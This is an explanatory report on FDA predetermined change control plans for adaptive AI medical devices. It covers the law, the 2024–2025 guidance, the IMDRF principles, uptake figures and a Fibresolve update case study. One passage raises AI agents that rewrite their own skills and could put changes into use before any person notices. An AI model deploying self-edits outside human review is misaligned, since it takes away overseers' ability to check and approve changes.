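# Predetermined change control plans for adaptive medical devices, and whether they fit AI agents that rewrite their own skills

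## Approving a device that will change after approval

A predetermined change control plan, or change plan, is a document in which the maker of a medical device lists changes it intends to make after the device goes on sale and sets the tests each change must pass. In the United States, the maker submits the plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, along with the application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the maker may release any change that follows the plan without applying again. The FDA has developed the idea mainly for devices that use artificial intelligence, especially software that makers train on patient data and retrain as more data come in.

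Device approval is poorly suited to software that keeps changing. Reviewers judge the evidence about one version of a product and approve that version. This causes little trouble for a bone screw but more for a model that reads scans, because part of the model's value is that it can improve with more examples, and because its performance can decline if nobody updates it.

### The three routes to market, and the rule on changes

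Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Unless the device belongs to an exempt type, the maker must send the FDA an application, known as a marketing submission, by one of three routes. To get a device cleared through a 510(k), the maker must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market (the "predicate"). De Novo classification is for devices that have no predicate but whose risks the FDA can control through its general rules for devices, with special rules for the type if necessary. Class III devices, the highest-risk class, need premarket approval under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e. Premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show, with evidence about the device itself, that it is safe and effective.

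Once a device is on the market, the size of a change determines whether the maker must submit it to the FDA. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use, meaning the purpose for which the FDA authorized it. The threshold is lower for an approved device, which needs a supplement to its original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The maker documents smaller changes in its own quality records and, for an approved device, reports them to the FDA periodically.

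For cleared software, the FDA looks at whether a change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, whether it affects the measures that guard against such harm, and whether it significantly affects clinical function or performance. Retraining a model can easily have a significant effect on performance, since improving performance is usually the goal. In its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA expected many changes to AI software to consist of retraining on new data or altering the model's architecture, and it counted both among the changes that would go to premarket review. Updates that a software company would consider routine could therefore each require a new application.

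### What happens to a model that stays the same

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung, on chest CT scans. The model performs well at launch. Then hospitals buy new scanners or change how they reconstruct images, the mix of patients shifts, and the disease itself may present differently. Radiologists adjust to these changes, but the model keeps applying what it learned from older images, and its performance on new ones declines until clinicians can no longer rely on it.

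The obvious remedy is to retrain on recent cases, and many vendors keep collecting data after launch. But re-approval was slow and expensive, especially for small companies, and privacy law could make part of the original training data unavailable. No one had set out when a decline should trigger an update or who was responsible for detecting it. González and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. That is very low for a technology marketed on its ability to learn, even allowing for possible unreported retraining and for the many products that had been on sale too briefly to show a serious decline.

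Letting makers update their devices freely would also have carried risks. If engineers just keep training a model on new cases, it can lose what it learned from the old ones, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also pick up biases from the clinics that supply the new data, or improve on average while doing worse for one group of patients. A regulator has good reason to want some control over updates, but the FDA's only means of control was to require a new application for each significant change.

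### Locked and continuously learning systems

In the 2019 paper, the FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A continuously learning algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce different outputs before and after an update.

Suppose a hospital's intensive care unit uses a model that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Engineers could retrain the model each January on the past year's patients, test it and install the new version. The same readings would then have the same effect on the alarm until the next update. Alternatively, software could retrain the model every night on that day's patients and install the new version automatically. Readings that set off the alarm on Monday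 may then fail to set it off on Tuesday, without any engineer having decided to make that change.

Both models change over the years, and a maker could propose a change plan for either. They differ in whether a person is involved in making the change. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA uses "continuous learning" for modifications that software implements automatically, and distinguishes these from manual modifications, in which a person acts, reviews or decides at some step. A single device may combine both kinds.

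The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), doubts that the policy accommodates nightly retraining. The firm notes that the FDA's glossary describes continual learning as a process in which changes typically go through well-defined implementation and validation, while the international standard behind the entry mentions only incremental training during operation. The FDA also expects full design controls for every modification under a plan, including verification and validation of the entire device. A team can do that once a year, but to do it every night the maker would have to automate the validation too. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates and recommends that makers discuss them with it beforehand, but King & Spalding warns that a company may not recover its development costs if its talks with the agency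 end without agreement. For now, the policy suits yearly retraining well and permits nightly retraining in principle.

### From discussion paper to guidance, 2019 to 2025

The FDA had already tried reviewing modification plans for several genetic sequencing tests when it published its discussion paper in April 2019. The AI software it had authorized until then was typically locked. The FDA wrote that the traditional model of device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies", and proposed that makers describe in advance how an algorithm might change as it learned and how they would keep those changes safe. The description would define a "region of potential changes" around the device as first authorized.

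The paper's hypothetical cases show where that region would end. One concerns an intensive-care alarm much like the one above. Its maker plans to reduce false alarms while keeping or raising sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the alarm catches. Retraining achieves this on independent data, and the maker releases the new version without further review. In a variant of the case, retraining changes neither figure, but the maker notices that the model can now detect instability 15 minutes before it begins, with the same sensitivity. This might be the more valuable gain for patients, but nobody had planned for it. The methods in the plan were not designed to test predictions, and a warning about the next 15 minutes means something different to a nurse than an alarm about the present. The FDA might therefore have to review a new plan before the maker could release the model with that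 claim.

The paper describes software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent films up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the software could begin to alert nursing staff directly once it reached a preset level of performance. Although this is a real change in the software's role in care, it could go ahead without new review because the maker had foreseen it and said how to test it. But the FDA did not think a plan for software that tracks how scars heal could properly extend to diagnosing melanoma, where the stakes for the patient are much higher.

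The discussion paper had no legal force, and the FDA acknowledged that it might need new powers to carry out the scheme in full. In January 2021 the agency issued an action plan in response to comments on the paper. It intended to publish draft guidance on change plans that year, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Action Plan* (2021). The draft did not appear until April 2023, after Congress had supplied the legal basis by adding section 515C to the device statute on 29 December 2022.

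Under that section, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a change consistent with an authorized plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement. The section applies to cleared and approved devices, with or without AI. For the De Novo route, the FDA relies on an older part of the statute. The section lets the FDA authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot market a weak product by promising to improve it later. The agency may also set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

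When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing device (the predicate) that has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a company could compare its device with a version that no reviewer had examined, and then add its own change plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

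The FDA issued its final guidance on 4 December 2024. It recommends a plan in three parts: a description of the specific modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, so makers may propose another approach, but they must follow the statute. A maker will probably need a new marketing submission before making a significant change that the plan does not list, or before making a listed change by methods other than those in the plan. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, on the 18th according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The summary accompanying the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts and the same three routes to market.

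### Agents that write their own skills

This policy depends on the maker naming the changes beforehand, which is hard to do for some newer AI systems. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some agents keep skills, which are stored instruction files or pieces of code that the agent loads for a particular type of task. An agent that compiles a monthly sales report might write down the steps that worked, load them the following month, and rewrite them when one of its data sources moves. A change that an agent makes to its own skills, prompts or supporting code is called a self-edit. Self-edits can shift the agent's behaviour from week to week even if the language model stays as its developer released it. The alarm that retrains every night keeps the same task, and its maker can say in advance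 what counts as doing that task better, but a self-edit may introduce a procedure or a source of data that no developer had considered. This resembles the alarm's unplanned 15-minute warning, except that the agent also writes the change and can put it into use, perhaps before any person has noticed. The question is whether permission given in advance can govern changes that the system itself will invent.

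## What the FDA's change control plan must contain

Whether advance permission can cover changes that a system invents for itself depends on how precisely the maker must describe a change beforehand. Section 515C, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, says only that a change plan "describes planned changes that may be made to the device", and prescribes no structure, test protocol or statistics. Those come from the FDA's non-binding guidance, and a maker that departs from it must still persuade reviewers that the device will stay safe and effective.

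Plans are also optional. In the webinar transcript published as *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that makers may still submit each significant change separately. They also called section 515C "self-executing", meaning that makers of any device could already submit a plan, even though the FDA's guidance for devices in general was still a draft.

| Point | Section 515C (binding) | FDA guidance (recommended practice and interpretation) |
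|---|---|---|
| Contents of the plan | Planned changes that would otherwise need a new submission | Three parts, with each change linked to its own tests |
| Release without a new submission | The change must be consistent with the authorized plan | The plan lists the change, and the maker carries it out by the plan's methods |
| Limits on the changes | A cleared device must stay substantially equivalent to its predicate | Changes stay within the intended use and a small number of specific items |
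| Labelling, notification, performance requirements | The FDA may require them | Detailed suggestions for each |

The details that are not in the statute come from the FDA's December 2024 guidance, which the agency reissued in August 2025. The FDA's page for the reissue has the same docket number and lists no changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August text as including a decision flowchart and appendices with example scenarios, but both were already in the December text. The National Law Review presents the August text as the final version of an "initial" one, but the December text was already final. The FDA may have reissued the guidance partly because it had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. None of these sources indicates a change of policy.

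### The planned changes and their risks

The first part of the plan, the Description of Modifications, lists each change separately, with the reason for it and the specifications the device will meet afterwards. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will carry out each change, and whether the change will reach every device or only some. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

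The FDA suggests three kinds of change that may suit a plan. A maker might retrain the model on new data from the same sort of patients to make it more accurate. It might extend the device to new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age. Or it might seek authorization for a particular group within the original patient population, once it has enough data on that group. The FDA does not treat this list as complete, and it warns that a change suitable for one device may not suit another with a different balance of benefit and risk.

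The last part of the plan is the Impact Assessment. For each planned change, the maker compares a device with only that change to the unmodified device and describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias against some patients. The maker also explains how the planned tests will control those risks, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if all of them are made. Suppose the maker of a heart monitor plans to make its alarm less easily triggered and also to accept signals from a cheaper, noisier sensor. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they could cause the monitor to miss emergencies. The assessment must also cover the rest of the product, since a change to the AI model can affect hardware or other software that depends on it.

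### The Modification Protocol

The Modification Protocol, the core of the plan, comes between these two parts. One of its stated goals is for the maker to generate the same information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keep it in its own records. An update therefore has as much evidence behind it as it would without a plan, but the reviewer examines the methods before anyone has results, instead of examining the results before release. The FDA divides the protocol into four components and recommends that the maker address all four for every planned change. A table with a row for each change and a column for each component lets a reviewer find the method that applies.

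Data management covers how the maker will collect, label, store and separate new data. Developers train a model on one set of data and often use a second, the tuning data, to choose between candidate versions. They measure performance on a third set, the test data, which must not have been used for training or tuning. The FDA expects the maker to keep the test data away from the developers, and generally to collect it from different sites than the training data. If the sites are the same, a model may score well because it has learned patterns specific to one hospital.

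Repeated updates make it harder to keep test data separate from training data. Each time developers see how a version scored on the same test set, they learn something about that set, and they can end up tuning the model to it without training on it. The FDA asks makers who intend to reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also asks how they will replace old cases as clinical practice changes, and how they will detect anyone adding or deleting data to influence the results.

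The maker also needs a reference standard, the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. If this relies on clinicians' judgement, the protocol should state how many clinicians there are, their qualifications, what information they see and how they settle disagreements. An error in the reference standard can make a worse model look better, especially if the clinicians and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

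In the retraining component, the maker identifies which parts of the software may change and which stay fixed. The FDA wants a justification for each planned change of architecture, such as adding layers to a neural network, which is a much bigger step than adjusting some of its coefficients. The maker also names what will trigger retraining, which may be a certain quantity of new data, a measured drift in the incoming data, or a date. The maker should also explain how it will avoid overfitting, where a model memorizes its training cases and does poorly on new ones.

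For performance evaluation, the maker sets the acceptance criteria, study design, measures and statistical tests. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. With only the last version as a reference, performance could decline slightly with every update and still pass, while comparing only with the original could let an update lose most of the gains made since. The maker should also examine high-risk groups of patients separately and check that a gain in sensitivity has not lowered specificity too much. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the device correctly identifies as not having it.

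If a change misses its criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The FDA allows a second test when an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a file of scans was corrupted. But the maker conducts the investigation, and only its own honesty prevents it from settling on a convenient explanation and testing again. Each extra attempt gives a weak model another chance to pass by luck.

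The last component, update procedures, covers the release. The plan describes how the new software will reach devices, what the maker will tell users, and what will happen to people still using an older version. For reusable equipment, the FDA asks how the maker will verify after an update that critical functions such as alarms still work. The maker should also plan how to monitor performance in real use and link adverse events to particular versions, and determine whether it can return devices to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

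Because so much of the evidence stays with the maker, the scheme relies heavily on the maker's quality system, the procedures and records that the law already requires. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a change plan if it finds that the manufacturing does not meet the quality system requirements. For a cleared device, it may withhold clearance only if failure to comply is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. An FDA rule effective 2 February 2026 replaces most of the American quality requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485, but the agency considers the two substantially similar.

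### A patient monitor, from plan to release

An appendix to the guidance describes six hypothetical devices. The first is an updated version of the intensive-care alarm from the 2019 discussion paper, and its maker again wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. In its plan, the maker promises to show that the false-alarm rate has fallen significantly and that sensitivity is within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. This margin is the largest drop in performance that still counts as "no worse" in the test.

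The FDA uses letters in place of the figures and notes that a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker then has to show that the new version catches more than 88%. A measured result of 89% may not be enough, because it comes from a limited number of patients and the true figure could be 88% or lower. The usual test is whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 88%.

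This takes more data than one might expect. If the 90% baseline is treated as exact and the new version is truly just as sensitive, the number of emergencies needed in the test set for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n ≈ 0.90 × 0.10 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,760

where 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval and 0.84 to the 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many. A maker may therefore be tempted to propose a generous margin, and the review of the plan is the FDA's opportunity to object.

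In the FDA's first scenario, the maker collects the data, retrains the model and tests it using the methods in the protocol. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker then updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version without a new submission to the FDA.

The second scenario repeats the 2019 example of an unplanned early warning. The FDA thought then that it might have to review a new plan, but its 2024 guidance states that the maker would need a new marketing submission to advertise the prediction. Even without the new claim, the maker apparently could not have released this version under the plan, because the plan called for fewer false alarms and the retraining did not reduce them.

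Makers can set acceptance criteria to suit the change. In the FDA's example of a device that helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder, both sensitivity and specificity must be significantly better than before. In its example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers, the planned improvement is speed, and sensitivity and specificity only have to stay at or above a preset level. In every example, the maker knew before retraining which measure it was trying to improve.

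### How far a plan can reach

The FDA's firmest limit on planned changes is that they must keep the device within its intended use. The agency cites section 515C as the authority, although that term does not appear there. For cleared devices, the limit follows from the requirement to remain substantially equivalent to the predicate, since devices with different intended uses cannot be substantially equivalent. For approved devices, it depends more on the FDA's reading of the statute.

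The FDA also generally wants changes to stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients a device is for. It believes it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would remain safe with new indications. It allows modest exceptions, such as naming an additional component the device can work with.

The example of software for skin lesions shows that a sensible improvement can easily fall outside the plan. The software analyses photographs to help primary-care staff with diagnosis, and its plan allows the maker to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Two new smartphones pass the tests, so the maker adds them. A thermographic camera, which records heat, needs a new submission because the plan does not mention that technology. A version for patients to use themselves also needs one, even though the analysis of the lesion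 would be the same, because a patient who gets a reassuring result may not see a doctor, and nobody assessed that risk when the FDA authorized the plan.

The final guidance looks more cautious than the 2019 discussion paper about what a plan may cover. In the 2019 example, feeding-tube software could start alerting nurses under its plan, but in the 2024 version the plan covers only better sensitivity and additional X-ray machines. The maker in the 2024 version also trains the software to find a collapsed lung on the same images with the same accuracy, and that change requires a new submission.

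A maker cannot avoid these limits by amending the plan, because the FDA expects most changes to an authorized plan to need a new submission. It reasons that altering the list of permitted changes, or the tests for them, will usually have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness. A shorter application, the special 510(k), may be enough when the maker is modifying its own device's plan and well-established methods exist to evaluate the modification. If the device itself has hardly changed, reviewers will concentrate on the new plan.

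A plan may also go through several drafts before authorization. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on it, the maker can withdraw the plan and the agency may still authorize the device. A maker can add a plan to a device already on sale, but staff in the FDA webinar said it would probably have to submit the device again.

### When a proposed change falls outside the plan

Before releasing a change, the maker checks whether the Description of Modifications lists it. If so, the maker checks whether it made the change by the methods in the Modification Protocol and met the performance specifications there. If both are true, the maker documents its analysis and releases the change.

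A change not listed in the plan falls under the ordinary rules for a device without one, so a minor bug fix may still need only documentation. The maker should also check the Impact Assessment, since an unlisted change may interfere with the measures that keep the planned changes safe. An agent's new skill would usually count as an unlisted change, however well it performed.

A listed change made by a method other than the one in the protocol will probably need a new submission, because listed changes are generally ones that would have needed a submission without the plan. In the FDA's example, a maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for patients with a particular condition, as its plan allows, but finds that it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Even if the retraining worked well, the maker must file a new submission,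 because its evidence for the change is not the evidence that the FDA agreed to accept.

The FDA calls it a deviation when a maker does not or cannot follow its authorized plan. A maker does not deviate by deciding against a planned change or by sending the FDA a new submission instead of using the plan. Deviations would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", statutory terms that have little to do with their everyday meanings. A device can be adulterated because it lacks a required premarket approval, and misbranded because its maker did not give the FDA a required notification. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan is, in law, selling a device the FDA has not authorized, even if the change improved it. The law prohibits shipping such a device across state lines, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court for an injunction.

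The FDA's guidance gives failure to meet the performance criteria as an example of a deviation from the plan, but it also tells makers to record such failures and withhold the change, so a maker that does this is following the plan. The sensible reading is that a maker gets into legal trouble only if it releases the failed version.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA applies the same three-part plan to changes that software makes automatically, though it acknowledges that these add complexity. It suggests that the maker set boundaries, or "guardrails", on automatic updates, and it will weigh the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and its own experience with such plans. It does not say what makes a good boundary. For the intensive-care alarm, a rule might let the software adjust its alarm threshold between two fixed values but not add a new input. When staff took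 questions in the FDA webinar, the agency had no specific recommendations for generative models, which produce text or images.

A boundary would partly meet the needs of a self-modifying system, because it limits changes without naming each one. But the FDA offers it in addition to the list of specific modifications, each with its own test, and does not suggest that it could replace the list.

A maker also has to state whether its updates will be global, with the same version going to every device, or local, with different versions for different hospitals or even individual patients. The ventilator software, for example, is updated locally; its maker retrains it for particular sites and installs the result only there. For local updates, the FDA wants the plan to describe what conditions at a site justify a change. Local updates may also need different monitoring. When every hospital runs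 the same version, all their reports add to the evidence about it, but if there are forty local versions, each hospital's reports mainly concern its own, and a rare fault in one could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Labelling and later comparisons

Users need to know that their device can change. The FDA recommends that the maker state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, the maker should describe what it changed, what data it used and how the device now performs. It should leave out planned changes it has not yet released, since a nurse who reads about a monitor's lower false-alarm rate will assume the monitor already has it. Claiming a change in the labelling that the maker has not made might be enough by itself to make the device misbranded.

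The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. Makers may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outsiders might not see enough to judge whether the tests are demanding.

Planned changes also complicate clearance, which depends on comparing a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. Under section 515C(c), the predicate must be the version from before any changes made under its plan. Suppose the FDA clears an alarm that gives eight false alarms a day, and an update under its plan reduces that to five. A competitor seeking clearance by comparison with this alarm must use the version that gives eight, even if hospitals have stopped using it. The FDA treats an authorized plan as one of a device's technological characteristics, so reviewers also consider the competitor's own plan in the comparison.

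If the first company later files a new submission for the updated alarm, it summarizes the changes made under the plan so that reviewers understand how the device now performs. But the FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate, because it in effect judged them when it agreed to the plan.

### The international principles of 2026

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators work to align their rules, issued a final document on predetermined change control plans on 6 August 2026, giving other countries a common reference (IMDRF, 2026). The United States started earlier. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the FDA let companies include change plans in their submissions for some time before Congress explicitly authorized it.

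IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) is less prescriptive than the FDA's guidance. It sets no requirements and does not define which changes are acceptable, leaving both to each country. Under its five principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and managed throughout the product's life. The plan has nearly the same structure as in the United States, with a Description of Changes, a Change Plan and an Impact Assessment. The Change Plan corresponds to the Modification Protocol but has two components, performance evaluation and update procedures. Data handling comes under performance evaluation, and retraining has no separate component, probably because the document covers all medical device software, much of which has no model to retrain. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined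 Change Control Plans* points out that most countries outside the United States seem to have no explicit guidance for devices other than software.

The forum allows for some practices that the FDA's guidance does not. Like the FDA, it expects that most revisions of an authorized plan will need new authorization, but it notes that some countries may let makers revise a plan in minor ways without it. It also warns that some countries may be stricter than the FDA and not permit changes for a single hospital or patient. Companies worried that a plan will delay their launch can, it says, submit the plan with the first change to the device instead of with the original application.

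The two texts also treat the combined effect of many changes differently. The IMDRF wants makers to monitor cumulative changes continually and confirm that the accumulating evidence still supports the device's intended use and risk profile. The FDA also expects monitoring after release, but it addresses cumulative effects mainly through the forecast in the Impact Assessment and by having makers test planned changes in combination. The IMDRF asks makers to describe the cumulative impact in advance only "where possible", and it does not share the FDA's recommendation to test each new version against both the original and the version immediately before it. Makers would do well to combine the two approaches, because monitoring can reveal effects that nobody forecast, and comparing each version with the original device can stop a poor one before it reaches patients.

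A company that sells in several countries may still need several plans, because countries differ on which software changes require a new submission and therefore on which changes belong in a plan. Some countries let makers certify their own products, so no regulator authorizes the device before sale. In those countries, the forum leaves it to the maker to ensure that a change plan is compatible with the rules.

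## Devices updated under an authorized plan

Before change plans were common, makers seldom retrained their devices, or at least seldom told the FDA when they did. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed 416 AI devices through 567 FDA authorizations up to July 2023. They counted an authorization as an update if the maker had compared the device with one of its own earlier AI devices in the same product class. By that measure, makers had updated 101 of the devices at least once, but they reported retraining the model on new data for only six. González and colleagues cite this result as under 2% of devices.

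Most updates added features the maker could sell. Fifty-five devices gained a new task, such as a wrist fracture detector that began to cover ankles and elbows, and 21 gained a new kind of input. The median wait for an update was 17 months. After adjusting for devices that had only recently come on sale, Wu and colleagues estimated that within two years about 20% of devices receive some update and 1.4% receive a retrained model.

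The same study also tested the effect of retraining. The researchers trained models to find collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, tested them at two others, and then trained them further on 5,000 X-rays from the new hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Further training raised the AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. One model improved from 0.645 to 0.883 on a Boston hospital's X-rays but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on those from its original hospital. Anyone who tested the retrained model only in Boston would have missed that decline. The method was crude because the extra training used only the new hospital's images, whereas a careful maker would mix in old ones.

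### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* analyzed every such device authorized in 2024 and found a change plan in 28 of 168 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. A later study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers of AI devices were not using plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*. The consultancy Innolitics counted 12 AI authorizations in the second quarter of 2026 that referred to a plan (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*). The FDA had already reviewed one of those plans as part of an earlier submission.

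None of these counts gives a current total, and adding them up would count some devices twice. The FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Since many of them predate the guidance on plans, the share of all authorized AI devices that have a plan is probably well below the one in six found for 2024. The FDA's device database now has a field for whether a device has an authorized plan, which should make counting easier, but the field does not show whether the maker has ever used the plan.

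### Fibresolve and its plan

The company IMVARIA has published the results of an update to Fibresolve, its software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble IPF, and they may need different treatment. When scans leave the diagnosis unclear, a surgeon may have to remove a piece of lung, an operation that some patients do not survive. Fibresolve analyzes a chest CT scan and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

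The FDA authorized the first version through the De Novo route in 2024 (DEN220040), but it had serious doubts about the evidence. The test covered 300 patients, 83 of them with IPF. Fibresolve met both of IMVARIA's goals, which were specificity above 80% and sensitivity no worse than that of five experts who reviewed the same patients' records. But in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA wrote that it "disagrees with these endpoints". The experts had followed strict criteria and identified only 13% of the IPF cases, so their sensitivity was easy to match. Their specificity was 96%, far above the 80% that Fibresolve had to beat. The scans were also old, dating from 2005 to 2018. The FDA concluded that the device offered "a small probable benefit" and required a study on modern scans after release.

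IMVARIA's plan permits three kinds of change, according to the FDA's clearance summary (2025). The company may alter the model's architecture, add training data, or add inputs such as age, sex and lung function tests, as long as the software still uses the CT scan. For each change, the company must show that the new version is non-inferior, using the same statistical standards as for the original device. The public summary gives no margin, sample size or pass mark, and it does not indicate whether the plan corrects the endpoints the FDA had criticized.

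The FDA appears to have authorized the plan on 7 November 2025, after it authorized the original device. Its clearance of that date describes the plan as an addition, and its summary of the original decision does not mention one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) instead states that the FDA authorized the plan with the original device. The date matters because a plan should come before the test it governs. The paper does not date the training or testing of the new version, and it cites a 2025 study that already used a Fibresolve model with inputs beyond the scan. It describes the acceptance criteria as fixed in advance, but an outsider cannot check the order of events.

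### Building and testing the second version

For version 2, IMVARIA kept the original image model and added a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate across the whole scan. The new model also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' outputs. If any of the three extra inputs is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

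The company trained the new model on the same patients as version 1, a group of more than 2,000, of whom 63% had the extra information. It made two of the changes its plan allows, to the architecture and to the inputs. Because it tested the two changes only together, the effect of the new architecture cannot be separated from that of the extra inputs.

The test used the same 300 patients as before, from two sites that had supplied no data for developing the original device. None of these patients appeared in the training data, so the model could not memorize its test cases. But the developers already knew how version 1 had scored on them, so the FDA's concern about reused test data applies.

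The protocol required version 2 to meet the original device's sensitivity and specificity endpoints, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues give as above 30% and above 80%. The 30% figure does not appear in the FDA's summary, where the sensitivity endpoint is the comparison with the experts. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

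| Patients | Sensitivity, version 1 | Sensitivity, version 2 | Specificity, version 1 | Specificity, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 (83 with IPF) | 41.0% (31.0–51.7) | 44.6% (34.4–55.3) | 86.6% (81.5–90.5) | 88.0% (83.0–91.7) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans (40 with IPF) | 55.0% (39.8–69.3) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) | 82.5% (73.7–88.8) | 84.5% (76.0–90.4) |
| 124 of those whose diagnosis was unclear without invasive tests (32 with IPF) | 53.1% (36.4–69.1) | 56.2% (39.3–71.8) | 85.9% (77.3–91.6) | 87.0% (78.6–92.4) |

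The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Both intervals are well above −10, so version 2 passed easily. The intervals for the differences are narrow despite there being only 83 IPF patients, because both versions analyzed the same scans and agreed on 290 of them.

Version 2 found three more cases of IPF and raised three fewer false alarms. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison, which would mean no sign of a difference, but the test appears to compare how many patients each version flagged, and both flagged 63. Of the ten results that changed, eight became correct and two became wrong. Comparing correct answers gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the gain could still be luck. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically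 significant, yet they also conclude that the extra inputs add information beyond the CT scan, which ten patients are too few to establish.

The 10-point margin is generous. A true fall in sensitivity from 41% to just over 31% would count as "no worse", although the software would then miss about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The company based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, so weaker evidence from a smaller study, with a wider interval, would have justified an even looser margin. The generous margin did not affect this result, because version 2 would also have passed with a margin of 2 points.

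The choice of patients is a bigger weakness. The FDA limits Fibresolve to scans with slices no more than 3 mm thick, and only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report the non-inferiority test only for the full group. Among the 137, version 2 found one more case of IPF than version 1 and raised two fewer false alarms. The interval for its specificity extends down to 76%, below the 80% endpoint. In 29 of the 300 patients, lung function data were missing and the software used version 1 instead, so the comparison could not reveal any harm from the new model in those patients.

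Subgroup results were broadly similar across scanner makers, hospitals and slice thicknesses. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases in patients whose lungs still worked well, so the new inputs did not help with early disease. When the researchers left out three other lung diseases that studies commonly exclude, version 2's specificity was 88.0%, slightly below version 1's 89.0%. The protocol called for a check that no subgroup had become worse, but the published subgroup analyses are exploratory and include no formal test of non-inferiority. The patients were also 85.7% white, so there is little evidence about how either version performs in other racial groups.

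IMVARIA was closely involved in the study. It is listed among the authors' affiliations, and the FDA identifies one author, Joshua Reicher, as its chief executive. The full architecture and training procedure are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model to check the figures. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the paper discloses the reuse of the old patients.

The results support only the claim that adding the new model did little or no harm on a set of old scans. They do not show that a plan can keep a device accurate as scanners and patients change, because neither the training data nor the test data were new. The comparison did not include the modern scans that the FDA wanted IMVARIA to study after release.

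### A broader plan for radiotherapy software

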